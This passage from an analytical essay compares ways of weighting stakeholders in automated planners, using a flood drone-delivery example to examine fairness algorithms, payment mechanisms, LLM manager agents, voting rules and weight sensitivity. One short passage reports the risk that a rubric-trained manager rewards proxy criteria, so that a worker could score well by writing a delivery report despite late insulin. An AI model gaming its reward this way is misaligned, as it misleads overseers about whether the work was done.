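| Empty | 16 × 16 | 0.6 to 34.6 seconds |
| Random obstacles | 32 × 32 | up to 32 seconds |
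| Empty | 48 × 48 | up to 12 seconds |
| den312d, with obstacles | 81 × 65 | 7 to 92 seconds |

Fair-ICTS never took more than about 3 seconds. Both algorithms found a plan less often as the number of drones rose, and generally more often on larger maps, where drones have more room to pass each other. The 92 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated limit of 60 seconds per run. Anand and colleagues also don't report how much the fairness tests reduced total welfare, which a board would need to know to decide whether the tests were worth applying.

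Even a perfect version would be fair only between drones. Both drones in the flood belong to the same operator, so equalising their welfare would not help the village. To protect stakeholders, someone would have to replace each drone's welfare with the stakeholder scores.

### Do operators have a reason to report honestly?

The algorithm needs each drone's cost per step, which only its operator knows. Anand and colleagues therefore add a payment rule meant to make honest reporting each operator's best strategy, whatever the others do. The mechanism takes the list of fair plans, picks the one with the highest total welfare at the reported costs, and charges each operator its critical value multiplied by the number of steps in its path. The critical value is the lowest cost the operator could have reported and still got that path.

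They state as a theorem that the rule rewards honesty and that nobody loses by taking part, but print no proof. The crossing example raises doubts. Suppose both plans are on the list. If the survey operator honestly reports 3, the parcel drone waits, as it would for any report above 1. The critical value is therefore 1, so the charge is 1 × 4 = 4 and the operator keeps 8 − 4 = 4. If the operator reports 0.5 instead, its own drone waits and the operator has 5 before any charge.

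The definitions don't make clear what the survey operator would then pay. If it pays nothing, it gains by lying. If it pays the same rate for each of its five steps, it is better off being honest. But an operator whose true cost is below its critical value would then gain by exaggerating that cost, since a shorter path would save it both flying costs and charges. A standard remedy is to charge each operator for the harm it does to the others. The parcel drone loses 1 by waiting, so the survey operator would pay 1 and keep 7, more than the 5 it could get by lying.

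The list of fair plans also depends on the reports, and a different payment wouldn't solve that problem. With a tolerance of 3, an honest survey operator has to wait and gets a welfare of 5. If it claims a cost of 4 per step, its reported welfare falls to 0 if it waits and 4 if it doesn't. The gaps between the two drones are then 4 and 1, so only the plan in which the survey drone doesn't wait is within the tolerance. The operator's real welfare rises to 8. Because the mechanism treats this one-plan list as fixed, it appears that no lower report would change the path, so the operator is charged nothing.

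The mechanism also assumes that everything except the cost per step is public, including how much each flight is worth. This may be realistic for a taxi company with published fares, but not for a hospital, which has a reason to exaggerate its estimate of its own need.

### Giving an operator extra weight

Anand and colleagues treat every drone alike. Kurtz and Abbas (2020), in *FairFly*, let an operator have more weight than others, provided the weight is explicit. Their planner looks only at when each drone finishes its mission. For drone n, it works out the shortest and longest flights that might satisfy the mission and measures how far along that range the planned flight lies:

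α_n = (planned length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

An α of 0 means the drone finishes as early as it could, and an α of 1 means as late as it could. The planner then maximises

−w · var(α) − (1 − w) · Σ v_n·α_n²,

where var(α) is the variance, a measure of how unevenly the drones are treated. The second term penalises long flights, v_n is the weight on drone n's lateness, and w sets how much evenness matters compared with speed.

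Kurtz and Abbas compared three versions on five simulated drones. The first was based only on evenness. The second used the full formula with w = 0.75 and equal weights. The third gave drones 1 and 2 a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1.

| Version | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 | Drone 5 | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness only | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 36 |
| Evenness and speed | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 33 |
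| Extra weight for drones 1 and 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 31 |

Considering only evenness makes every drone as late as its mission allows, which is perfectly equal but benefits no one. Giving two drones extra weight saves them three steps in total and delays drone 5 by one step. Total lateness also falls, as might be expected, because the two drones' weights rise from 1 to 10 without any others falling, so lateness as a whole counts for more and evenness for less. If the weights had to add up to a fixed number, it would be easier to separate the effect of favouring two drones from the effect of giving less weight to evenness.

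The planner tries combinations of flight lengths, starting with the fairest, until it finds one the drones can fly. With D drones and up to H steps each, the number of combinations grows in proportion to H^D, so five drones with ten steps have about 100,000 and twenty drones have 10²⁰. The planner skips combinations that it can rule out using earlier results, but it may then return one that is fairer than similar combinations but not the fairest of all. In simulations with 5 to 20 drones, its plans were fairer than those of the planner it extends and slightly less robust, meaning they satisfied the missions by a smaller margin. The first round of replanning in flight was about 50% faster because the flights were shorter.

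Kurtz and Abbas expect operators to negotiate the weights and to pay for priority. An open price is easier to challenge than a hidden preference, but the people under the flight path take no part in the negotiation.

### When a language model delegates the work

A path planner receives its values and costs as numbers, but a language model that manages other agents may have to ask a stakeholder what they want, then put the answer into words for the agents that do the work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes such a manager, which splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to AI and human workers. The manager may not be able to see how much weight the stakeholder gives to matters such as cost, speed and quality. A worker may see only its own tasks, messages and files. If the manager never tells the worker scheduling the drones that insulin matters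 more than water, that worker has no way to know.

The experiments tested managers based on GPT-5 in 20 simulated projects, including a marketing campaign and a bank's licence application, with five runs of each. Both scores below range from 0 to 1.

| How the manager worked | Goals achieved | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Took random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
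| Assigned every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Assigning all the work at once achieved more than managing it step by step, but met fewer constraints. GPT-5 achieved more of the goals than the older GPT-4.1, but was no better at matching the stakeholder's preferences or communicating with them. GPT-5 split tasks into smaller ones 217 times and sent 213 messages, while GPT-4.1 split tasks 15 times and sent 509 messages. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern is still a reason to measure preference matching separately, because a manager can get better at finishing work without getting better at finding out what the stakeholder wants.

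*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) trains a manager to find out what a stakeholder wants by asking a few questions, then write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. A rubric for the flood might give 0.6 to "insulin reaches the village within six hours" and 0.4 to "every household gets water". Software or another language model scores the finished work from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the weighted sum is used in place of the stakeholder's judgement. The rubric is in plain language and the worker gets it as part of its instructions, so the stakeholder can read it and change a weight without retraining anything.

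In training, the manager first imitates example conversations and rubrics. It then gets a reward when its rubrics lead to work that scores well on an expert-written reference rubric, minus a penalty for the questions it asks and the resources used to check the criteria. Masters and colleagues used 175 office tasks for training and kept 44 for testing. A worker made eight attempts at each test task, and the manager picked one.

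| Guidance for worker and manager | Score with one attempt | Score with the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rubric after the first stage | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rubric after both stages | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Experts' rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Without a rubric, eight attempts were no better than one, because the manager couldn't tell which one the stakeholder would prefer. The fully trained manager closed about 70% of the gap between using no rubric and using the experts' rubric. The second stage of training helped on average but not consistently. It did better than the first stage on 22 tasks and worse on 19.

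A language model played the stakeholder in these conversations, and there was only one worker, so the results don't show whether the method works with a real village or a team of agents. The penalty for questions also gives the manager a reason to stop asking before it understands the answer. Masters and colleagues warn that the manager may learn criteria that only tend to accompany good work. For example, it might reward a detailed delivery report because well-run deliveries usually have one, and a worker could then earn that reward by writing the report even if it delivered the insulin late.

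Both systems also serve one stakeholder at a time. A rubric's weights apply to attributes, like the residents' 0.8 for insulin and 0.2 for water, so a manager could follow the hospital's rubric perfectly and leave the village out. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each stakeholder a separate language-model agent. They have not tested the design, and they list several ways such agents can fail to represent their stakeholders' preferences. The agent that speaks first or argues most fluently can dominate the discussion, and existing systems tend to assume that a fixed set of instructions can capture a stakeholder's values, with little checking that the instructions are right.

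Forster and colleagues propose having each agent rank the options and combining the rankings with a voting rule, to limit the effect of eloquence. They cite a comparison in which mediation by a language model sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while a voting rule tended to raise overall utility. The flood example shows how voting can have that effect. The hospital and the operator both rank the plans A, B, D, C, and the residents rank them C, B, D, A. A majority prefers A to every other plan, so rules based on pairwise majorities pick A and ignore the size of the residents' 70-point shortfall. The Borda rule, which gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, ties A and B at 6 points each. Removing Plan D changes the points to 2, 1 and 0, and A then beats B by 4 points to 3, even though D is worse than B for everyone.

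## Setting the weights and testing what they change

The emergency board gave the residents a weight of 0.45 and the hospital and the drone operator 0.275 each, and nobody has yet asked it to justify those numbers. The drone operator might well question a county board's right to decide how much a company's costs matter. The residents might accept that right and still ask why their weight is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

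### Who may set the weights

A legal duty, where one exists, is the strongest basis for a weight. The wealth manager in Kurz and colleagues' study owes the client loyalty by law, so any weight on the manager's own interests needs justification. But a duty rarely specifies a number. A law that obliges a county to protect life might forbid it to trade insulin for cheaper flights, but wouldn't determine whether the village's weight should be 0.45 or 0.5. Such a duty is easier to express as a floor on the residents' score than as a weight. The drone company's directors also have a legal duty, but they owe it mainly to the company, which is a good reason not to let them set the village's weight.

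An elected board can choose the number that the law leaves open, and voters can remove the board if it chooses badly. The board can also delegate the choice if it sets limits, for example by letting an official set the residents' weight between 0.42 and 0.50. An engineer who tunes the weights until the plans look sensible has no such mandate. However, the board's voters may not be the people the drones serve. Two hundred villagers in a county of fifty thousand are too few to vote anybody out, and people in a village just across the county line can't vote there.

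Agreement among the stakeholders avoids this problem, because people can hardly complain about terms they freely accepted. How free that choice was depends on what would have happened without an agreement. The operator can ground its drones for a week during talks, but a household that needs insulin tonight can't wait. An agreement also has no authority over people who weren't invited to the talks.

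A vote doesn't require unanimity and takes less time. But if each of the three stakeholders had one vote, Plan A would beat Plan C by two to one, and giving each person a vote instead would let the largest group decide. Voting seems better suited to choosing among weights that already respect everyone's basic needs than to deciding whether a minority's needs count.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose matching the kind of participation to the risk. They write about governing language models, but the scheme would fit other systems. Low-risk decisions get public comment and hearings, medium-risk ones get citizen panels and workshops, and in high-risk ones the affected groups share the formal decision and can veto it. In the flood, the village would presumably veto A and the hospital C, which would leave B. With other plans, vetoes could rule out every option. Vetoes would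 be safer in March, when the board sets the weights and a deadlock means another meeting, than on the night in November.

For the flood, it is probably best for the law to set the floors, the stakeholders to propose weights, and the board to decide and sign. Before it signs, the board needs to know how the weights will affect the plan.

### What the residents' weight changes

A sensitivity test varies one weight and records where the winning plan changes. Suppose the residents' weight is w and the hospital and the operator split the rest equally, so each has (1 − w)/2. The weighted sums are then:

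- Plan A: 85 − 65w
- Plan B: 59 − 7w
- Plan C: 40 + 50w

A and C are equal when 45 = 115w, so the switch point is w ≈ 0.391.

| Residents' weight | A | B | C | Weighted sum picks | Weighted Nash product picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **68.75** | 57.25 | 52.50 | A | A |
| 0.30 | **65.50** | 56.90 | 55.00 | A | B |
| 0.39 | **59.65** | 56.27 | 59.50 | A | B |
| 0.40 | 59.00 | 56.20 | **60.00** | C | B |
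| 0.45 | 55.75 | 55.85 | **62.50** | C | C |

Raising the residents' weight from 0.39 to 0.40 changes the residents' score from 20 to 90, the hospital's from 90 to 40 and the operator's from 80 to 40. The winning total rises only from 59.65 to 60.00, because two plans always have equal totals at the weight where the planner switches between them. Someone who monitors only the total will therefore miss the changes that matter most to the people affected.

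A quick way to find the switch point between plans A and C is to calculate G/(G + L), where G is the other parties' average gain from choosing A over C and L is the residents' loss. Here the hospital gains 50 and the operator 40, so G is 45. The residents lose 70, so the switch point is 45/115.

The shortcut also works when the hospital and the operator have unequal weights. If the operator got all the remaining weight, G would be 40 and the switch point 0.364. If the hospital got it all, G would be 50 and the switch point 0.417. The board's 0.45 is above this whole range, so Plan C wins for this flood however the board divides the remaining weight between the two.

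The last column of the table uses a weighted version of the Nash product, which raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying:

W = u_H^(w_H) × u_R^(w_R) × u_O^(w_O)

Plan A wins when the residents' weight is below about 0.28, Plan B between 0.28 and 0.41, and Plan C above that. As the weight rises, the residents' score still goes from 20 to 90, but now passes through 52, while the hospital's falls from 90 to 60 and then to 40. A weight of 0.40 selects Plan B under this rule but Plan C under the other, so a board that publishes its weights without the combination rule tells the public little about which plan it will choose.

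The scores need testing too. With the board's weights, the residents' score under Plan A would have to be 35 instead of 20 for A to tie with C. If their score under Plan C were 75 instead of 90, A and C would tie at 55.75 and B would win with 55.85. With the original scores, no set of weights could make B win, but only because C scored so high for the residents. If the planner might have overestimated that score by 15 points, the board would learn more from checking the forecast than from arguing about the second decimal place of a weight.

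Weights set in March will also apply to future floods, with different plans and switch points, so testing them on one example isn't enough. *SEED-SET* automates the search for informative test cases, including ones for drones that fight fires and rescue people. One statistical model predicts the measurable results of a scenario, and another learns from paired comparisons which results a stakeholder prefers. The software uses both to choose which scenarios to simulate next, and it generated up to twice as many of the most useful test cases as rival methods. GPT-4o, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, stood in for the stakeholders. The method also assumes that stakeholders report their preferences truthfully and never change them. A county board could get much of the benefit by trying its weights on the last five floods.

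### Ways of arriving at the numbers

Suppose the board asks the hospital, the residents and the operator each to propose weights for all three parties. The hospital proposes 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for the residents and 0.2 for the operator. In the same order, the residents propose 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the operator proposes 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The board could average these proposals, take the median weight for each party, use them to open a negotiation, or ignore them and apply a principle of its own.

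| Method | Hospital | Residents | Operator | Weighted sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | A |
| In proportion to each party's largest possible loss | 0.313 | 0.438 | 0.250 | C |
| Average of the proposals | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 | C |
| Median of the proposals, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | A |
| Negotiation (one possible result) | 0.305 | 0.390 | 0.305 | A |

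Equal weights are a reasonable starting point because nobody has to defend a difference and nobody can lobby for one. Sahoo and Chhawacharia start with equal weights for the components of each risk they score, then stakeholders revise the weights in discussion and researchers check them against past incidents. But under equal weights, a stakeholder's share depends on how the list is drawn up. Entering the village twice, as in the earlier audit, gives it half of the total weight, well past the switch point.

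Weighting by need or exposure to harm protects the people who could lose most, who often also have the least bargaining power. The weights in the table are proportional to the most each party could lose in the choice among the three Pareto-optimal plans: 50 points for the hospital, 70 for the residents and 40 for the operator. The best argument against this method is that it counts need twice, because the residents' 70 points are already in the scores and the weight then multiplies them by 70. With equal weights, A beats C because 50 + 40 is more than 70, but with these weights C beats A because 70² (4,900) is more than 50² + 40² (4,100). A board that believes large losses deserve this extra emphasis should say so, and one that doesn't should reserve such weights for considerations the scores leave out, such as the village having gone without help in the last flood.

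Sahoo and Chhawacharia combine exposure with expertise. Each of seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities, gets a weight proportional to e^u, where

u = α × (fit between the group's view and the risk model) + β × expertise + γ × impact.

The fit is the logarithm of a probability, and α is 1 for everyone. β ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, while γ ranges from 0.8 to 2.0 and is highest for affected communities. Suppose every group has the same fit and scores 1 for both expertise and impact. A community with β = 0.5 and γ = 2.0 then has u = 2.5 plus the fit, while technical experts with β = 1.5 and γ = 0.8 have u = 2.3 plus the fit. The community gets only about 22% more weight than the experts, which is surprisingly little for a proposal that criticises existing governance for favouring technical expertise. The formula also weights the groups without showing how to merge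 the priorities they propose. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on real decisions.

Averaging the proposals takes every party's view into account and leaves no one in sole charge, but it also rewards exaggeration. Plan C wins on the average by only a third of a point, and if the operator had proposed 0.2 for the residents and 0.5 for itself, Plan A would have won by 3.3 points. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that their own method of combining weights may not account for strategic manipulation and differences in power.

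The median is resistant to this tactic, because the operator's exaggerated proposal leaves all three medians unchanged. But that resistance is less attractive when the extreme proposal comes from the residents waiting for medicine, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If the residents raised the 0.6 in their proposal to 1.0, the median would still be 0.3 before rescaling.

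Negotiation lets the parties explain what they need and trade what they don't, and they are more likely to respect a result they helped to make. Its obvious weakness is unequal bargaining power, but the parties may also bargain over differences in weight that don't affect the plan. The hospital and the operator could slowly raise their offer to the residents from 0.30 to 0.39 without either losing a point. The residents would then have the largest weight of the three and the plan they like least. The parties would do better to negotiate over the plans themselves, or at least to refer to the switch points as they bargain.

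*A general space-time model for combinatorial optimization problems (and not only)* (Barbati, Corrente and Greco, 2018) offers a rule for groups whose members need to make concessions to one another. The rule finds the best score each stakeholder could get, expresses each stakeholder's shortfall under a plan as a percentage of that best score, and chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the flood, the largest shortfall is 78% under Plan A, 56% under C, 50% under D and 42% under B, so the rule picks B. No one has to agree on weights, but the rule treats a 42% shortfall for the operator as equal to a 42% shortfall for the village, a judgement the village might want to contest.

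### Does a weight-setter only move the bias?

A sceptic could say that all this replaces the engineer's bias with the board's. The planner used to favour the operator because somebody set it to minimise cost, and now it will favour the stakeholders the board favours.

Barbati and colleagues' worked example gives the sceptic some support. A town must choose which facilities to build, such as a school and a healthcare centre, and whether to put each in the North or the South. In one version, a central planner gives three council committees weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with no reason given. The two heaviest committees care mostly about the environment, so the environment gets about 70% of the combined weight. Equal committee weights would have lowered that only to about 60%, so the choice of committees affected the environment's share more than the choice of weights did.

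In another version, the software shows a single decision-maker six plans, and she marks as good three that put most of the facilities in the South. The software turns her answers into possible rules, she picks one, and the next six plans all have to satisfy it. After two rounds she accepts a plan in which facilities earn 12 ratings of satisfactory or better in the South and one in the North. The method found what she wanted efficiently, but it used no input from anyone in the North. The example was invented to illustrate the mathematics, but a real board could easily repeat the pattern.

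Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that choosing weights is political, but reply that supposedly neutral methods hide the same politics. They argue that stating the weights makes the trade-offs "explicit and contestable". This is a good but limited answer to the sceptic, because people in the village can go to a meeting and object to a weight of 0.45, which they couldn't do if it were hidden in a cost function they had never heard of.

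A published weight can still be hard to contest. A board that privately preferred Plan A could set the residents' weight at 0.39 and truthfully announce that the residents count for more than anyone else. The residents could detect this only if the board also published the plans, the scores and the switch point, and their objection would have an effect only if someone had the power to change the weight.

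Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose that groups who can't agree first explain the sources of their disagreement, then run a sensitivity analysis to see whether it affects the decision. In the flood, a disagreement over whether the residents' weight should be 0.42 or 0.50 doesn't matter, because both weights lead to plan C. A disagreement between 0.38 and 0.42 does matter, because those weights lead to different plans. If the groups still can't agree, the decision defaults to the most protective assessment by a directly affected community. This default works when one community bears the risk, but the hospital's patients are directly affected too, and the plan that protects them best does the least for the village.

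Once sensitivity tests show the board the weights at which the recommended plan changes, it may be tempted to choose weights that produce the plan it wants. Keeping the results from the board would be worse, because it would then sign off on weights it didn't understand. One safeguard is to have the board publish its weights before the tests and give a reason for every later change.

### Three views of an overtaking car

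Suryana and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on the cyclist problem described earlier, in which a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with one 3.5-metre lane in each direction. The speed limit is 30 km/h, nothing is coming the other way, and the law forbids overtaking. The scenario came from a real incident in which a Tesla driving itself stayed behind a cyclist, while a human driver overtook illegally.

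The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The planner offers four trajectories.

| Trajectory | What the car does | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Overtakes with minimal clearance | Driver |
| Medium gap | Overtakes with more clearance | Driver and cyclist |
| Large gap | Overtakes with wide clearance, well into the other lane | Cyclist and driver |
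| Following | Stays behind the cyclist | Policymaker |

The score of a trajectory T is

S(T) = B(w) × Σ_i w_i × Σ_b α_ib × F_ib(T).

F_ib(T) measures from 0 to 1 how well the trajectory satisfies stakeholder i's reason b, averaged over the whole trajectory. α_ib is how important that reason is to the stakeholder, and w_i is the stakeholder's weight. In this test each stakeholder has only one reason, so every α is 1. B(w) is the balance factor.

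The formulas behind F help explain why the small-gap overtake won with equal weights and following came last. The policymaker's score at a given moment falls by about 18% for each metre the car is over the line, and the driver's score falls by the same proportion for each second of close following beyond the driver's patience. A car 3.5 metres over the line, where the law forbids it to be at all, still gets 0.50 from the policymaker, while ten seconds of close following beyond the driver's patience brings the driver's score down to 0.14. The overtaking car is also over the line only briefly, so the average falls very little.

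Scores fall at the same rate per metre of lawbreaking as per second of impatience because Suryana and colleagues set both constants to 0.2, though nothing in the scenario requires this. They acknowledge that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing. Such an officer would score every moment over the line as 0, which would count much more heavily against overtaking. The finding that the small gap wins therefore applies to these particular curves and is weak evidence about what three real people would prefer.

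Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, also reports a related simulation in which such scores can trigger a new plan. An ordinary controller followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal after 35 seconds. A second version looked for a new path whenever any stakeholder's score fell below 0.7. The driver's score did so after 11.5 seconds, and the car then overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The 0.7 threshold works rather like a weight, since it determines how unhappy the driver must be before the planner considers breaking the law, so it needs the same public justification.

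When Suryana and colleagues varied the weights, the small gap won when the driver had a lot of weight, the large gap when the cyclist did, and following when the policymaker did. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winner. They describe ties for the medium gap but no region where it wins outright, so this compromise may be in the same kind of dent as Plan B. They show the boundaries on a coloured triangle but don't state the weights at which the winner changes. A regulator would need those weights to judge how close equal weights are to a different decision.

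They also suggest running the test in reverse, to infer which weights could have produced a chosen trajectory. This could help an outsider who has the scores but not the software. If the villagers see that Plan A was chosen and know that the planner uses a weighted sum, they can work out that their weight was at most 0.417, however the board divided the rest.

Suryana and colleagues added the balance factor because they think meaningful human control rules out ignoring any stakeholder. Its formula is

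B(w) = [1 − √((1/n) Σ(w_i − w_i*)²) / √(Σ(w_i*)²)] × min(w_i / w_i*),

where n is the number of stakeholders and w_i* is an ideal weight, here 1/3 for each. For weights of 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for each of the others, the first square root is 0.189 and the second is 0.577. Dividing one by the other gives 0.327, and the smallest ratio of a weight to its ideal is 0.6. The factor should therefore be (1 − 0.327) × 0.6 ≈ 0.40.

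Suryana and colleagues report 0.487. Leaving out the division by 0.577 gives (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 ≈ 0.487, so their software probably omits that step. The dissertation repeats the formula and the 0.487.

The mistake can't have changed which trajectory won, since the balance factor scales all four scores equally. With the flood board's weights, the printed formula gives a factor of about 0.71. Plan C's total falls from 62.5 to 44.2, B's from 55.85 to 39.5 and A's from 55.75 to 39.4, so C still wins. Suryana and colleagues write that designers who want a different decision may sometimes have to adjust the balance factor as well as the weights. With their formula, adjusting the factor could change the decision only if the software were also choosing the weights.

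The factor also fails when the cyclist's weight is at or near 0, which is the case it was built for. If the weight is 0, so is the factor, and all four trajectories tie at 0, so the planner has no basis for choosing the ones that are safer for the cyclist. If the weight is 0.001, the scores are tiny, but their order is almost exactly what it would be without the cyclist. Even a simple minimum weight would protect the cyclist better.

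### What to see before signing

The board can fit what it needs on one page. For the flood, with equal weights for the hospital and the operator, the page would look like this:

| | Plan C (chosen at 0.45) | Plan B (rejected) | Plan A (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's score | 40, a loss of 50 | 60, a loss of 30 | 90, no loss |
| Residents' score | 90, no loss | 52, a loss of 38 | 20, a loss of 70 |
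| Operator's score | 40, a loss of 40 | 58, a loss of 22 | 80, no loss |
| Residents' weight at which it wins, weighted sum | above 0.391 | never | below 0.391 |
| Residents' weight at which it wins, weighted Nash product | above 0.415 | 0.276 to 0.415 | below 0.276 |

Each loss is the party's shortfall, as in the earlier audit. A note should record that Plan B rules out Plan D. The page should also show what the points stand for, because it is easier to approve a loss of 32 points for the residents than to approve insulin arriving after 22 hours instead of 14.

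The rejected plans matter most when the board dislikes the winner. A member who thinks Plan C burdens the hospital too much might suggest lowering the residents' weight a little. Under the weighted sum, Plan C would still win until that weight fell below 0.391, and then Plan A would win. Plan B, the compromise, is marked "never," so the board would have to change the rule to get it.

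## Changing the weights as beliefs, time and circumstances change

Once the board has signed, the planner could keep giving the residents a weight of 0.45 for years. Fixed weights can fail if the stakeholders disagree about what will happen, if some can wait longer than others, or if values and circumstances change.

### When stakeholders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem, which supports a fixed weighted sum, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017) drop that assumption in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

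If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead agree beforehand that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal split.

A robot that looks at the cake first and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). Alice can get the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob only if r is at most 1/3. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so no single r gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the two people would still expect at most 20.

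Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by each party's own beliefs, exactly when, for some set of starting weights, it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have split the cake.

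The starting weights stay fixed. Someone who compared whole policies before the cake arrived, with a weight of 0.5 on each party's own expectation, would also choose the bet. The weights shift only when the robot decides after looking. If the parties hold the same beliefs, the rule multiplies every weight by the same number, so the relative weights don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

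In the flood, suppose the hospital and the operator each thought there was an 80% chance that the river would peak tonight, and the residents thought 50%. When the river does peak tonight, the rule multiplies the residents' weight of 0.45 by 0.5 and the other two weights of 0.275 by 0.8. This leaves the residents with about 0.34 of the total, below the switch point of 0.391. If the plans' scores haven't changed, the planner moves from Plan C to Plan A, and the village's score falls from 90 to 20 because its residents were less sure that the river would peak.

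Unlike Alice and Bob, the residents would have had no reason to want the shifting weights. By their own beliefs, they could expect 55 from them (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 90), against 90 from the fixed weights. The theorem guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy, but not that each party gains when shifting weights replace fixed ones. The residents would have needed a starting weight of about 0.51 to get Plan C whatever the river did.

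The obvious objection is that the rule penalises people for being misinformed. A village without power or a phone signal will probably forecast worse than a hospital with both, but its people matter just as much. Even the bet in the cake example is less attractive than it looks. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have produced a total of 40. Alice and Bob both expect 27 from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour.

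The case for the rule depends on what happens if the parties can't agree. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) is mainly about countries that might either share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones, and a policy that looks good to both sides makes sharing more likely. This is a reasonable argument for parties who can walk away and can withstand losing a bet, but the village can do neither.

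The theorem also assumes that the parties know the policy and one another's beliefs when they agree to it, and that they still disagree after hearing each other out. Everyone has to commit before the observation, because Bob would gain by backing out once he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefit depends on the parties keeping to the contract after the bets are settled. They leave for later work the case in which the parties keep some control over the system, which is the usual case for a public board. The board would do better to choose one forecast, apply it to everyone's scores and leave the weights unchanged.

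### Patient and impatient stakeholders

People can agree about what will happen in the future and still differ in how much they care about it. Economists describe this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each year of waiting. With a factor of 1/3, $3 million next year is worth $1 million now.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a planner that adds up the discounted rewards of several parties. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it costs each of them $1 million, in a year when they earn nothing, and then brings each $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these values, in millions of dollars:

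| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. If they expand in any year instead of a year later, Alice gains 0.67 and Bob loses 1.67, so expanding then raises the total only if Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. Their weights start out equal, but Alice's discount factor is twice Bob's, so her weight relative to his doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and passes 2.5 in year two.

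The best strategy therefore has to count the years. A strategy that depends only on the state of the hotel must do the same thing every year until the hotel expands. It could toss a weighted coin, and expanding with a probability of 1/4 each year gives a total of 13.67, which is better than expanding at once or never but worse than counting. (Bahmani and colleagues print 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, but the 13.67 fits only the reverse.)

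They prove that there is always a best strategy that involves no randomness, depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far, and eventually settles on whatever the most patient party prefers, with the next most patient party breaking ties. Their algorithm finds that long-run plan first. It then calculates what each party would gain or lose by departing from the plan at each step, continues until no departure can raise the total, and works backwards from there to find the best early moves.

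This takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, as long as the discount factors aren't too close together. In one family of examples, factors of about 0.526 and 0.524 require looking 762 steps ahead, and factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249 require 120,324. The problem is no easier for strategies that don't count steps. Even when two parties receive identical rewards, deciding whether such a strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

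Bahmani and colleagues timed the algorithm on randomly generated problems. With 30 states and two parties, it took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and less than 0.02 seconds when it was about four times the other. Run time grew in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. They also tested up to 100,000 states, but those timings exclude the slowest part, finding the long-run plan. The computation looks practical for moderately sized problems, but the tests didn't examine whether real people have discount factors this steady.

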